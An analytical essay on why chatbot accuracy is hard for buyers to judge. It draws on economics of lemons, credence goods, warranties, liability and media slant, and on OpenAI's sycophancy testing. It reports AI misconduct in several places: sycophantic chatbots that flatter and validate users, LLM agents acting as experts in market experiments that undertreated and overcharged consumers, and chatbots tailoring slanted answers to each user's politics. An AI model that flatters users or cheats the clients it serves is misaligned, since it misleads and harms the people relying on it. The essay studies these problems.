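OpenAI had declared a "code red" before. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explains that the company does this whenever it wants everyone to concentrate on one goal. The competition had changed, though, because Google had released a widely praised model two weeks earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman's memo warned staff to expect "rough vibes" and economic headwinds.

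Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that subscribers continued to leave at a troubling rate. Some may have left because they were dissatisfied with its accuracy, but people also cancel because of price, a better rival or the loss of a model they liked, and the total doesn't separate these reasons.

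### What OpenAI tests now

After the April episode, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would help with flattery that becomes tiresome and errors that users eventually discover, but not with errors they never discover.

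The sycophancy test for GPT-5 was the most direct response, because it measures what the chatbot wrote rather than whether the user enjoyed it. In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for related harms, covering answers that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and answers to people who show signs of delusion or mania. By the release of GPT-5.1 in November, both sets of tests were part of its standard pre-launch checks.

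OpenAI uses two kinds of measurement for these problems. Offline tests resemble a worst case, using long, difficult conversations in which an earlier model had already behaved badly. Online measurements estimate how common the problems are among real users and, OpenAI notes, can pick up changes in how people use a model.

Tests with simulated users and online experiments can give different results, as they did for GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes a test in which simulated users try to draw the model into an unhealthy attachment. In that test, 3.7% of messages broke OpenAI's rules, up from 0.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant, the previous model in the series. OpenAI says the difference was not statistically significant and that it saw no increase in such messages during online experiments. It released the model and said it would investigate why the two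 measurements differed.

As in April 2025, the company decided to launch based on encouraging results from real users. But the online check in 2026 was for bad answers, whereas the earlier tests measured user satisfaction. The company also published a score it used in the 2026 decision, so outsiders can question it. However, the card gives no threshold, so they can't tell how bad the score would have had to be to stop the launch.

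The GPT-5.5 Instant system card has no section on sycophancy. Emotional dependence overlaps with sycophancy, but a chatbot can endorse a poor business plan without encouraging emotional dependence. OpenAI may still run a sycophancy test before each launch, as it said it would. But unless it publishes the results, users can't tell whether a new model flatters them more than the last one.

Factual accuracy gets more attention. To test GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI gave it the prompts from conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, and an AI grader with web access checked its answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a similar test, which measured whether the new answer contained any error and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly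 less likely to repeat the reported ones.

Reports of factual errors are much more useful feedback than the thumbs signal of April 2025. A thumbs-up can mean that an answer was correct, kind or flattering, while an error report identifies a problem that OpenAI can check. The grader also judges whether the new answer is true, so the model can't pass by being more agreeable.

The test still depends on what users notice, because a false claim that nobody questioned never enters the collection. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI partly filled this gap with two more sets of prompts that do not require a user to have noticed a mistake. One was drawn from ordinary conversations that involve many facts, and the other from difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The new model made fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant on all three sets. It improved most on the medical, legal and financial questions,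 where users would often struggle to check the answers.

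## When buyers cannot check accuracy

Someone who tried both GPT-5.5 Instant and its predecessor would struggle to tell which gave more accurate medical answers, because they would have to recognise the errors. When buyers cannot judge quality, good products can lose to bad ones even though every buyer would prefer the good ones.

### What buyers can find out, and when

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before they pay, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. A shopper can measure a table in the shop but has to open a tin of soup to learn how it tastes. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't reliably judge even after using them. After a surgeon removes an appendix, for example, the patient feels much the same whether or not it was diseased.

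AI answers fall into all of these classes:

| The user asks for | What they can find out | When | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that sorts a list of addresses | Whether it runs and sorts the list | Within seconds | Close to a search good, if they can test it on a free version before subscribing |
| A restaurant tip | Whether they enjoyed the meal | That evening | Experience good |
| An explanation of their knee pain | Whether the pain goes away, which it might have done anyway | Perhaps never | Credence good |

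The boundaries between these classes are not sharp. A program can run without errors and still have a security hole, and the diner never learns that the restaurant next door was better. An answer's class also depends on who is asking. A physiotherapist has less need to ask about the knee pain, but could judge the explanation immediately.

Users may judge a chatbot by the answers they can check and assume that the rest are equally good. This is reasonable to the extent that chatbots that are accurate on one subject tend to be accurate on others. But a company that improved only the checkable answers would impress these users just as much as one that improved everything.

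### How bad products drive out good ones

George Akerlof explained in 1970 why hidden quality can ruin a market. His main example was used cars, where the seller knows whether the car is a "lemon" (a bad one) and the buyer doesn't. The same reasoning applies to AI assistants. Suppose that an accurate assistant is worth $30 a month to a buyer and costs $20 to supply, while an inaccurate one is worth $10 and costs $5. If buyers can't tell them apart, the most they will pay for either is the average value. When a share $s$ of the assistants on sale are accurate, that is

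$$P = 30s + 10(1-s) = 10 + 20s$$

Accurate suppliers cover their costs only if $P$ is at least $20, so they need to make up at least half the market.

| Accurate share of the market | Price | Profit on an accurate assistant | Profit on an inaccurate one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $26 | $6 | $21 |
| 50% | $20 | $0 | $15 |
| 40% | $18 | −$2 | $13 |
| 0% | $10 | none on sale | $5 |

At 40%, accurate suppliers lose money and leave. Buyers then realise that only inaccurate assistants remain, and the price falls to $10. Every buyer would have paid $25 for an assistant they knew to be accurate, and its supplier would have made $5, but that sale never happens. With many grades of quality, the best suppliers leave first, which lowers average quality and the price, so the next best leave too.

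A market that starts above 50% is also at risk if suppliers can change their quality. At 80%, an accurate supplier makes $6 per customer but could make $21 by letting accuracy slip, as long as nobody notices. An AI company can do this overnight by switching to a cheaper model, an option the owner of a good used car doesn't have.

The argument depends on several assumptions, and AI markets break most of them to some degree:

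- Buyers know how many of the products are good, though not which ones. In reality, chatbot users have to guess. If they guess too high, accurate suppliers can survive with less than half the market, but buyers pay more than the average assistant is worth.
- All suppliers charge the same price. AI companies sell subscriptions at several prices and also give away free versions. The price of a free version can't fall when trust does, so distrust would reduce use or subscriptions instead.
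- Accuracy costs more for every customer. This is partly true, because checking sources or reasoning for longer uses computing power each time. But a company pays for training only once, however many customers it has. Once it has trained an accurate model, it has little reason to withdraw it. The danger is that it never pays for the training in the first place.
- Hidden quality is unrelated to visible quality. Advances that help a model write working code may also improve its medical explanations, so users who reward one may get some of the other.
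- Buyers have nothing else to go on. AI companies have reputations to protect, and rankings compare their models.

These differences help explain why the market for chatbots has grown instead of collapsing. The problem is more likely to take a milder form, in which companies invest less in accuracy that users can't check than those users would pay for.

### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

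*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how buyers behave in a small market of this kind. The researchers recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions each: ten on whether a picture of skin showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Each correct decision earned 30 coins, worth about $0.10. Participants learned immediately whether each decision was right, then saw a new set of ten systems, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it.

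Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group, and the researchers didn't tell participants how many. They also varied what participants could see:

- With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they saw an accuracy score for each system. A low score always meant a bad system, but a third of the bad systems had high scores too.
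- With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the good systems with certainty. The researchers tested this only with nine bad systems, on 30 people.

The researchers expected people to get about 55% of the decisions right by themselves. The table compares this with the chance that a delegated decision would be right, and gives the share of decisions that participants delegated under no or partial disclosure:

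| Bad systems | Right if picked at random | Right if picked from the high scorers | Decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 67.5% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 of 10 | 22.5% | 34% | 33% |

Participants should have delegated every decision when three of the ten systems were bad, and none when nine were. They did delegate less as the number of bad systems rose, but the drop was far too small. They also misjudged how many systems were bad, guessing too high when there were three and too low when there were six or nine, and their guesses didn't improve with experience. With nine bad systems, they still delegated a third of their decisions, whereas Akerlof's buyers would have abandoned the market. In a real market, that much demand would keep bad suppliers in business.

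Showing the accuracy scores didn't change how often people delegated, but it helped them avoid bad systems. With three bad systems, people who saw the scores earned 36 more coins per ten decisions, or about 1.2 more correct results. With six, the gain was 24 coins, enough to offset most of the harm from doubling the number of bad systems. With nine, the gain was only 8 coins, which could have been due to chance.

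Full disclosure helped much more, adding 91 coins per ten decisions in the market with nine bad systems. But participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, though they could see which system was right 90% of the time. Deciding the rest themselves cost them 147 coins on average, nearly a fifth of what they would have earned by delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. Seeing nine bad systems may also have made participants suspicious of the tenth, but this is hard to tell without a full-disclosure group that saw fewer bad systems. An accurate supplier can therefore lose customers even when they can see that it is accurate.

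The experiment made learning easier than it is for most chatbot users, because immediate feedback made every answer an experience good. People would presumably learn even less about credence goods. The gap between good and bad systems was also much wider than the gap between commercial chatbots. A system that gets 85% of yes-or-no questions wrong would be useful to anyone allowed to do the opposite of what it recommends. Smaller differences harm users less but are harder to notice. The experiment also tests only the buyers' side of Akerlof's argument, because no real sellers set prices or chose how accurate to be.

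### When a warranty is convincing

An accurate supplier could try to prove its quality by doing something that an inaccurate one couldn't afford to copy. Michael Spence analysed such signals in 1973, using education as his example. Employers can learn something from a degree, even one that teaches nothing useful, if it is easier for able people to get. Similarly, a signal of accuracy works only if it costs accurate suppliers less than it costs inaccurate ones.

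A warranty can meet this condition. Suppose the accurate assistant makes one serious error per customer each month and the inaccurate one makes five. Customers detect a share $d$ of these errors, and a supplier promises to pay $W$ dollars for each one detected. The warranty then costs the accurate supplier $dW$ per customer and the inaccurate one $5dW$. Suppose also that buyers pay $30 for an assistant with a warranty and $10 for one without, leaving aside any payouts they expect.

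The accurate supplier makes $10 before payouts, so it can afford the warranty if $dW$ is no more than 10. The inaccurate supplier would gain $20 by passing as accurate, so copying the warranty doesn't pay if $5dW$ is at least 20. The warranty therefore separates the two when

$$4 \le dW \le 10$$

If the payout is $10 per error, buyers can use the warranty to identify the accurate supplier only if customers detect at least 40% of errors. If customers detect only 20%, the inaccurate supplier pays out $10 a month to gain $20, so it will offer the warranty too.

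A larger payout can make up for a low detection rate, but only to a point. If customers detected one error in 100, the payout would have to be at least $400 per error on a $30 product. Customers would then have a strong incentive to provoke or invent errors, and suppliers would dispute every claim.

No payout works if customers are much worse at detecting the inaccurate assistant's errors than the accurate one's. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the detection rates for the accurate and inaccurate assistants. The payout must be at most $10/d_A$, or the accurate supplier loses money, and at least $4/d_B$, or the inaccurate supplier copies it. A payout can meet both conditions only if $d_B$ is at least 40% of $d_A$. In the experiment by Hosking and his co-authors, crowdworkers caught roughly 57% of false answers written in a cautious tone and 9% of those in an authoritative tone. If the accurate assistant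 were cautious and the inaccurate one authoritative, the payout would have to be about $44 to deter the inaccurate supplier. That would cost the accurate supplier about $25 per customer, well over the $10 it makes.

Some companies do sell warranties on AI, mostly for results that they and their customers can measure. Cognition's *AI should earn its keep* offers business customers of the company's coding agent, Devin, up to $10 million in credits if the engineering hours Devin saves are worth less than what they spent on it. This guarantees productivity and only indirectly accuracy, since code with a hidden flaw could still count as time saved.

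Armilla's *AI Insurance* describes a scheme closer to the warranty in the example. A developer promises a business customer that its product will meet agreed targets, which can include accuracy, and the warranty pays out if the product misses them. Several insurers, including Swiss Re, back the scheme. Errors are detected by an agreed test, so the customer doesn't need to notice each one, but the warranty covers only what the test measures.

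The law is another obstacle. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, calls AI performance guarantees "somewhat of a legal gray area", partly because the legal tests vary between American states. It advises companies to define exactly what they guarantee, such as an accuracy threshold, because AI products make probabilistic decisions.

### Why companies don't all publish their error rates

An accurate supplier could also publish its error rate. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why almost every other supplier should then do the same. Suppose that five assistants have error rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and that buyers assume any silent supplier has the average error rate of all the silent ones. If nobody publishes, buyers assume 6% for each of them. The suppliers at 2% and 4% do better by publishing. The average among the remaining three is then 8%, so the supplier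 at 6% publishes too. That leaves an average of 9%, so the supplier at 8% also publishes. Only the worst supplier has nothing to gain, and buyers can work out its error rate from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

Voluntary disclosure works if publishing is free, if buyers can trust the figures, and if they notice when a supplier publishes nothing and infer that its figures are probably poor. These conditions often don't hold. Erlei and colleagues review research which found that sellers disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, and make products harder to compare. For example, makers of healthier foods tend to publish nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of less healthy foods often don't.

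AI companies have even more room to be selective, because a chatbot's error rate depends on the questions, and a company can publish the tests on which its model did well. Unravelling requires users to treat a missing score, such as the sycophancy score absent from GPT-5.5 Instant's system card, as a sign that the model did badly. But most users never read a system card, and those who do can't tell why a score is missing.

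Governments can make disclosure compulsory, which has worked better in some markets. According to the same review, report cards improved hygiene practices in restaurants and drew customers to those with higher grades. Report cards for healthcare providers also affected where patients went, but gave providers a reason to avoid high-risk patients. An AI company could similarly lower its published error rate by training its chatbot to decline difficult questions.

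### Liability in markets for expert advice

Liability makes a supplier responsible if its product fails. Economists have tested it in experimental markets for credence goods, where an expert knows what the customer needs and the customer doesn't. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran such experiments with people and AI models.

Each market had four experts and four consumers. Each consumer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the expert could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the consumer. Consumers saw each expert's prices and then either chose an expert or stayed out of the market and earned 1.6.

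An expert can cheat in three ways:

- Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment for a big problem. An AI company would be doing this if it sent a hard question to a small, cheap model.
- Overtreatment means giving the expensive treatment for a small problem.
- Overcharging means giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one.

Overcharging is a realistic concern for businesses that pay for AI by the token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model might write "Damascus" as two tokens while its provider bills for four. The customer sees the same word either way and can't prove, or even know, that the bill is wrong. The researchers show that providers have an incentive to overcharge and that charging by the character would remove it, though they don't accuse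 any provider of overcharging.

Erlei compared three sets of rules. Under the first, experts could do as they liked. Under the second, verifiability, consumers could see which treatment they received, so experts couldn't bill for a different one. Under the third, liability, experts had to solve the consumer's problem.

In theory, verifiability should be enough to stop experts from giving the wrong treatment. An expert who charges 3 for a treatment that costs 2 to provide, and 7 for one that costs 6, makes a profit of 1 on either and so has no reason to give the wrong one. Competition should push all experts towards prices that earn the same profit on both treatments.

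In single-round markets where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played every role, no AI consumer chose an expert under the free rules or under verifiability, but all of them did under liability. The AI experts charged too much, and the AI consumers expected them to cheat. The experts usually would have cheated unless their instructions told them to care about the consumer. These instructions didn't bring in any customers, because consumers couldn't see them.

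People trusted each other more, and about two thirds of human consumers chose a human expert even without any rules. Verifiability did not change that share, but liability raised it to 78%. Only 44–50% of human consumers chose an AI expert under the free rules. Their wariness was justified, because these experts had instructions to maximise their own profit and always undertreated and overcharged. Under liability, 77–78% chose an AI expert, about the same as for human experts.

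Liability guaranteed that the consumer's problem was solved, but the AI experts still overcharged. In two of the three versions, consumers ended up with about a quarter less than they got from human experts under the same rule.

In another experiment, disclosing the AI's goal helped even without liability. Human experts could delegate to an AI and choose its goal: the expert's own profit, an equal split, or the largest total gain for both sides. When consumers could see the goal, 80% chose an expert, compared with 66% when they couldn't. The share of consumers who chose a profit-maximising AI fell from 53% to 11%. But the experimenters ensured that the stated goal was the real one, while users of a commercial chatbot would have to trust the company's statement.

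Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the simulations with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. Liability again brought every consumer into the single-round markets. Under verifiability, experts with no stated goal attracted every consumer by charging low prices, even though they intended to undertreat them. When the markets ran for 16 rounds without liability, nearly all consumers eventually took part, but experts kept cheating unless instructed to care about fairness or the total gain. Letting consumers recognise experts from earlier rounds had mixed effects.

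These experiments make a good case for liability, but they make it look easier than it is. The rules prevented experts from leaving a problem unsolved, so nobody had to notice a failure, prove it and make a claim. Real liability, like a warranty, depends on someone detecting the failure. One advantage of liability is that, after a serious injury or loss, a court can call expert witnesses and establish an error that the user could never have recognised alone.

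The experts also always knew the right treatment, while an AI company often doesn't know which of its chatbot's answers are wrong. It therefore can't avoid liability just by deciding to be honest. It might respond to liability by improving its model, raising its prices or having the chatbot refuse more questions. Many users would dislike more refusals, judging by the complaints about overrestriction in Anthropic's interviews.

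### What AI companies promise in 2026

AI companies accept very little responsibility for accuracy. For *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues read the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat as they stood in November 2025. None of the six companies gave any assurance of accuracy, and all disclaimed warranties. Paying customers got no more protection on this point than free users.

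OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January, are typical. The company does not warrant that its services will be accurate, and users accept that they rely on the output at their "sole risk". If OpenAI is liable anyway, the terms limit the total to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For someone paying $20 a month, that is $240. Users who don't opt out of arbitration can sue individually only in a small claims court, and they can't join a class action. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set a similar limit based on six months of payments, or $120 for the same subscriber. These limits apply only as far as local law allows, and OpenAI has separate terms for most of Europe.

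Both companies also leave checking to the user. Anthropic warns that answers may contain serious inaccuracies even when their level of detail makes them look accurate, and tells users not to rely on them "without independently confirming their accuracy". This advice is sensible for a program or a restaurant tip, which users can check, but they are unable to follow it for a credence good.

In its terms for Copilot, its consumer chatbot, Microsoft (2025) went further and described the product as "for entertainment purposes only". After people mocked the phrase on social media, a spokesperson said it dated from Copilot's launch as a search companion and that the company would change it, as reported in ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*. Removing the phrase would not commit Microsoft to accuracy, because the terms also disclaim every kind of warranty.

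Business customers get little more, since OpenAI's *Business Terms* make them solely responsible for evaluating whether the output is accurate. OpenAI's *Service Terms* tell users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to always verify its output, which trained clinicians, at least, can realistically do.

Businesses that offer their customers a chatbot can be liable for its mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts and regulators are holding businesses responsible when their chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy. An airline can check its chatbot's answers about fares much more easily than a passenger can, and it has more power to demand improvements from the model's supplier.

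But businesses may find it hard to insure against these claims. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. This could make businesses more careful about accuracy, since they would have to pay for mistakes themselves. It could also leave injured customers with a claim against a company that can't pay.

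Responsibility is even less clear when an AI agent acts for the user. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but loses it on an unauthorised bet. The researchers it describes argue that nobody currently has to repay the user.

Even a company with a very accurate chatbot has reasons not to guarantee its accuracy. Users with a guarantee might stop checking answers, and a single flaw in the model could produce thousands of claims under the guarantee on the same day. A refusal to guarantee accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a chatbot is inaccurate. But when every company disclaims accuracy, buyers can't use the disclaimers to work out which chatbot is better.

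The law firm Faegre Drinker notes in *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) that most vendors of generative AI disclaim all liability for accuracy. It proposes that vendors take on more responsibility by selling a completed service instead of access to an agent. A vendor could, for example, charge for correctly processed invoices and correct any mistakes at its own expense. The customer can check an invoice against the order and the payment, but someone who asked a chatbot about knee pain has no such records to check the answer against.

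## Reputation when readers judge by what they already believe

A company whose terms guarantee nothing may still take care over accuracy, because customers who catch it being careless can leave. In 1981 the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained how reputation can take the place of an enforceable promise, and Carl Shapiro developed the argument in 1983. A supplier keeps its quality up if future business is worth more than the savings from cheating now.

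Suppose again that an accurate assistant costs $20 a month to supply and is worth $30 to a buyer. The supplier could secretly switch to a version that costs $5. Each month, 5% of customers leave for unrelated reasons, and a customer with the cheap version has a probability $d$ of discovering the switch and leaving for good. At a monthly price $P$, honesty pays if

$$\frac{P-20}{0.05} \ge \frac{P-5}{1-0.95(1-d)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad P \ge 20 + \frac{0.79}{d}$$

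If customers always find out within a month, a price of $20.79 is enough to keep the supplier honest. If only 10% find out each month, the price has to be about $27.90. Below about 8%, the price would have to exceed the $30 the assistant is worth, so reputation can't protect quality at any price buyers would pay.

The argument therefore depends on customers eventually discovering quality. With credence goods they may never discover it, but they still form opinions of the supplier. Someone who can't check a chatbot's answer can at least compare it with what they already believe.

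### How a true report can damage trust

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, modelled how news outlets report when readers judge accuracy by what they already believe. In their model, readers want only the truth, and outlets want only a reputation for accuracy. Some outlets always report the truth. Ordinary outlets have imperfect evidence and can misreport it. Readers don't know which kind they are reading.

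Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a claim, R, is true and thinks a source is equally likely to be perfect or ordinary. An ordinary source's evidence is right 60% of the time, and the reader assumes for now that such a source reports its evidence honestly.

- A perfect source reports R whenever R is true, so the reader expects it to do so 80% of the time.
- An ordinary source reports R when R is true and its evidence is right, or when R is false and its evidence is wrong. The reader expects this 56% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4$).

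If the source does report R, the probability that it is perfect becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.56} \approx 59\%$$

If it reports that R is false, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.44} \approx 31\%$$

The reader's trust falls to 31% even if R is false and the source is perfect, because a surprising report is more likely to come from a source that makes errors. This happens even though the reader reasons correctly and has no wish to hear that R is true.

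This gives an ordinary source a reason to report R even when its evidence points against R. If readers never learn the truth, ordinary sources in the model's equilibrium report R as often as perfect ones do. To raise its rate of reporting R from 56% to 80%, an ordinary source has to report R about 55% of the time when its evidence points against it. When R is false, the source then says so only 27% of the time, compared with 60% if it were honest. Readers who expect this slant don't trust a source more for reporting R, so slanting gains it no trust, though it would if readers expected honesty.

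For their formal results, Gentzkow and Shapiro assume readers who are less certain than this reader, so evidence from an ordinary source could change their best guess. They show that slant can then make everyone worse off, including the outlets, because readers will pay less for distorted reports.

People seem to trust sources that share their views. In a 2002 survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30% of conservatives believed all or most of what Fox News said, compared with fewer than 15% of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were under 20% of conservatives and over 35% of liberals. The model predicts this pattern, but people who simply enjoy hearing their own side would give the same answers.

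### Later feedback and rival outlets

Slanting becomes risky if readers may learn the truth. A source whose report turns out to be wrong can't be perfect, so the reader's trust in it falls to zero. The table shows how often the reader in the example must learn the truth for honesty to be the source's better strategy. The figures are for a source that has no opinion about R beyond its evidence and wants to maximise the reader's average trust.

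| Ordinary source's evidence is right | Trust after a report of R | Trust after a report against R | How often the reader must learn the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 59% | 31% | 69% |
| 75% | 55% | 36% | 40% |
| 90% | 52% | 43% | 17% |

A more accurate source gains less by slanting its reports, and contradicting good evidence does it more harm. As chatbots improve, less feedback should therefore be enough to make honesty worthwhile, at least on subjects where users sometimes learn whether an answer was right.

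Gentzkow and Shapiro looked for unslanted reporting in areas with fast feedback. Weather forecasters are very reliable. When they forecast a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. Sports fans have strong loyalties, but they can check predictions against results within days. Between 1994 and 2000, the sports editor of *The New York Times* showed no overall favouritism towards the two New York football teams. The editor picked the Giants to win more often than average and the Jets less often.

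Competitors can also provide the feedback. Suppose readers learn the truth by themselves 20% of the time, which is too little to keep the 60% source honest. If rival outlets check its story and 70% of the remaining readers see their reports, the total rises to 76% ($0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7$), which is enough. In the model, rivals report what they find because they have their own reputations to protect. If the outlets share an owner and a reputation, they confirm each other's mistakes, and adding more outlets does not help.

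Some evidence from American television supports the prediction about competition. Gentzkow and Shapiro compared the speaking time that local news gave George W. Bush and Al Gore before the 2000 election. Across 58 markets, each additional station with local news was associated with a more equal split, by about a third of a standard deviation. But equal time isn't the same as accuracy, and the number of stations explained only about 8% of the differences between markets.

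### When readers enjoy confirmation

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, started from a different assumption, that readers like news that agrees with them. They also dislike obvious slant. If the facts are $d$ and a reader believes $b$, a newspaper that reports $n$ at a price $P$ is worth

$$U = u - c\,(n-d)^2 - k\,(n-b)^2 - P$$

Here $u$ is the basic value of reading a paper, $c$ is how much the reader dislikes slant, and $k$ is how much they want confirmation. The report that pleases this reader most is a weighted average of the facts and the belief:

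$$n = \frac{c\,d + k\,b}{c+k}$$

If $k$ is zero, every newspaper reports the facts, even a monopoly. Suppose instead that $c$ and $k$ are equal, so the best report is halfway between the facts and the reader's belief. Let the facts be 2 on a scale of economic news where higher numbers are better.

| Readers' beliefs | Report from a single newspaper | Reports from two competing newspapers |
|---|---|---|
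| Everyone believes 4 | 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Spread evenly from −4 to 4 | 1 | −2 and 4 |

Competition only lowers the price when all readers share a belief, but it makes the slant worse when their beliefs differ. In this example, a single newspaper aims at the average reader, whose belief is 0, while two rivals aim at −6 and 6, beyond their most extreme readers. Similar newspapers have to undercut each other's prices, so each moves away from the other until moving further would lose it more revenue from departing readers than it would gain from a higher price.

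A reader of both newspapers can still recover the truth. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that papers slant by leaving facts out, not by making them up. In their hypothetical example, unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. A gloomy paper reports the new rate without the old one, and a cheerful paper reports a rise of 0.2 points without giving the rate. Someone who reads both can work out that the rate rose from 6.1% to 6.3%. This works because the papers slant in opposite directions. If both were gloomy, the second would add only the few facts that the first, being slightly gloomier, had left out.

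The two models imply conflicting policies. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggested countering bias on Al Jazeera, the Arabic news network, by supporting more media competition in the Middle East, since rivals would expose its distortions. Mullainathan and Shleifer warned that new Western channels might mostly attract viewers who already shared their views and push Al Jazeera towards more extreme positions.

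### What newspapers and their readers do

*What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) is the largest test of whether newspapers follow their readers' politics. It compared the language of 429 American daily newspapers with speeches in Congress. In 2005, for example, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. So a newspaper that preferred "death tax" in its news coverage counted as leaning Republican.

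Newspapers in more Republican areas used more Republican language. Readers' politics explained about 22% of the variation in slant within states, while who owned the newspaper explained about 4%, which could have been chance. The share due to readers may be larger, because Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that about 63% of the variation in their measure of slant is noise. The relationship also held when they predicted an area's politics from its churchgoing, which local newspapers are unlikely to influence. This makes it less likely that the relationship arose because newspapers shaped their readers' politics.

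Slant also appears profitable. The average newspaper's slant was close to the one that would earn it the most, and moving one standard deviation away would have cost it about 18% of its variable profit, though the true figure could be anywhere from near zero to twice as large.

The measure compares newspapers with each other, not with the truth, so it can't show that any of them was inaccurate. It also can't show why readers prefer like-minded papers. They may enjoy the agreement or mistake it for accuracy.

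An experiment can separate the desire for accuracy from the desire for confirmation by telling people that an outlet is biased. Readers who want only accuracy should then be less interested in the outlet, even if it favours their side. In *The Demand for News Accuracy*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth gave Americans different information about an outlet's bias and offered them a newsletter with its articles. Demand fell only when the bias went against the reader's politics. At least some people therefore want confirmation strongly enough to offset their concern about accuracy, as Mullainathan and Shleifer assumed.

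Habit also affects which news people follow. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) gave Facebook users a simple interface that prompted them to choose their news sources actively. The partisan slant of the news they followed fell, and their choices moved closer to what they had said they wanted. When the interface also gave information about the sources, users chose substantially more reliable ones. Anyone judging by what these users had followed before would have overestimated their taste for slanted news.

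### A chatbot with an audience of one

Users also judge chatbots partly by whether the chatbots agree with them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. They enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, but the one-sided facts made their attitudes more extreme. Both motives from the news models seem to be at work, since people took agreement as a sign of fairness and also liked it.

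Readers don't always prefer agreement to balance. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the participant's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people had to choose between two slanted fact-checking chatbots, and 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Neither option was balanced, so the result doesn't show how many people would choose a slanted chatbot over a balanced one.

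The biggest difference between a chatbot and a newspaper is that a chatbot can give each person a different answer. A newspaper prints one story for everyone, which can remove its incentive to slant the story. Suppose half of its readers think R is 80% likely and the other half think it is 20% likely. Reporting R raises trust in the newspaper to 59% in the first group and lowers it to 31% in the second, for an average of 45%. Reporting against R produces the same average, so the newspaper gains nothing by slanting. A chatbot that tells each user what they already believe raises trust to 59% in both groups.

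Chatbots can already adapt in this way to some extent. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters through its custom instructions and memory, then asked it eight questions on other topics. Its answers varied with the politics it could infer from those statements. Some of this variation is harmless, since recommending church to a churchgoer isn't an error. But the same ability would let training reward a different slant for each user.

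Competitors also find it harder to correct false answers given in private. A rival newspaper can correct a false story where the same readers can see it, but only the user sees most chatbot answers. Users can compare experiences, as they did with OpenAI's sycophantic update, but a false statement about one person's knee pain gives others much less to compare.

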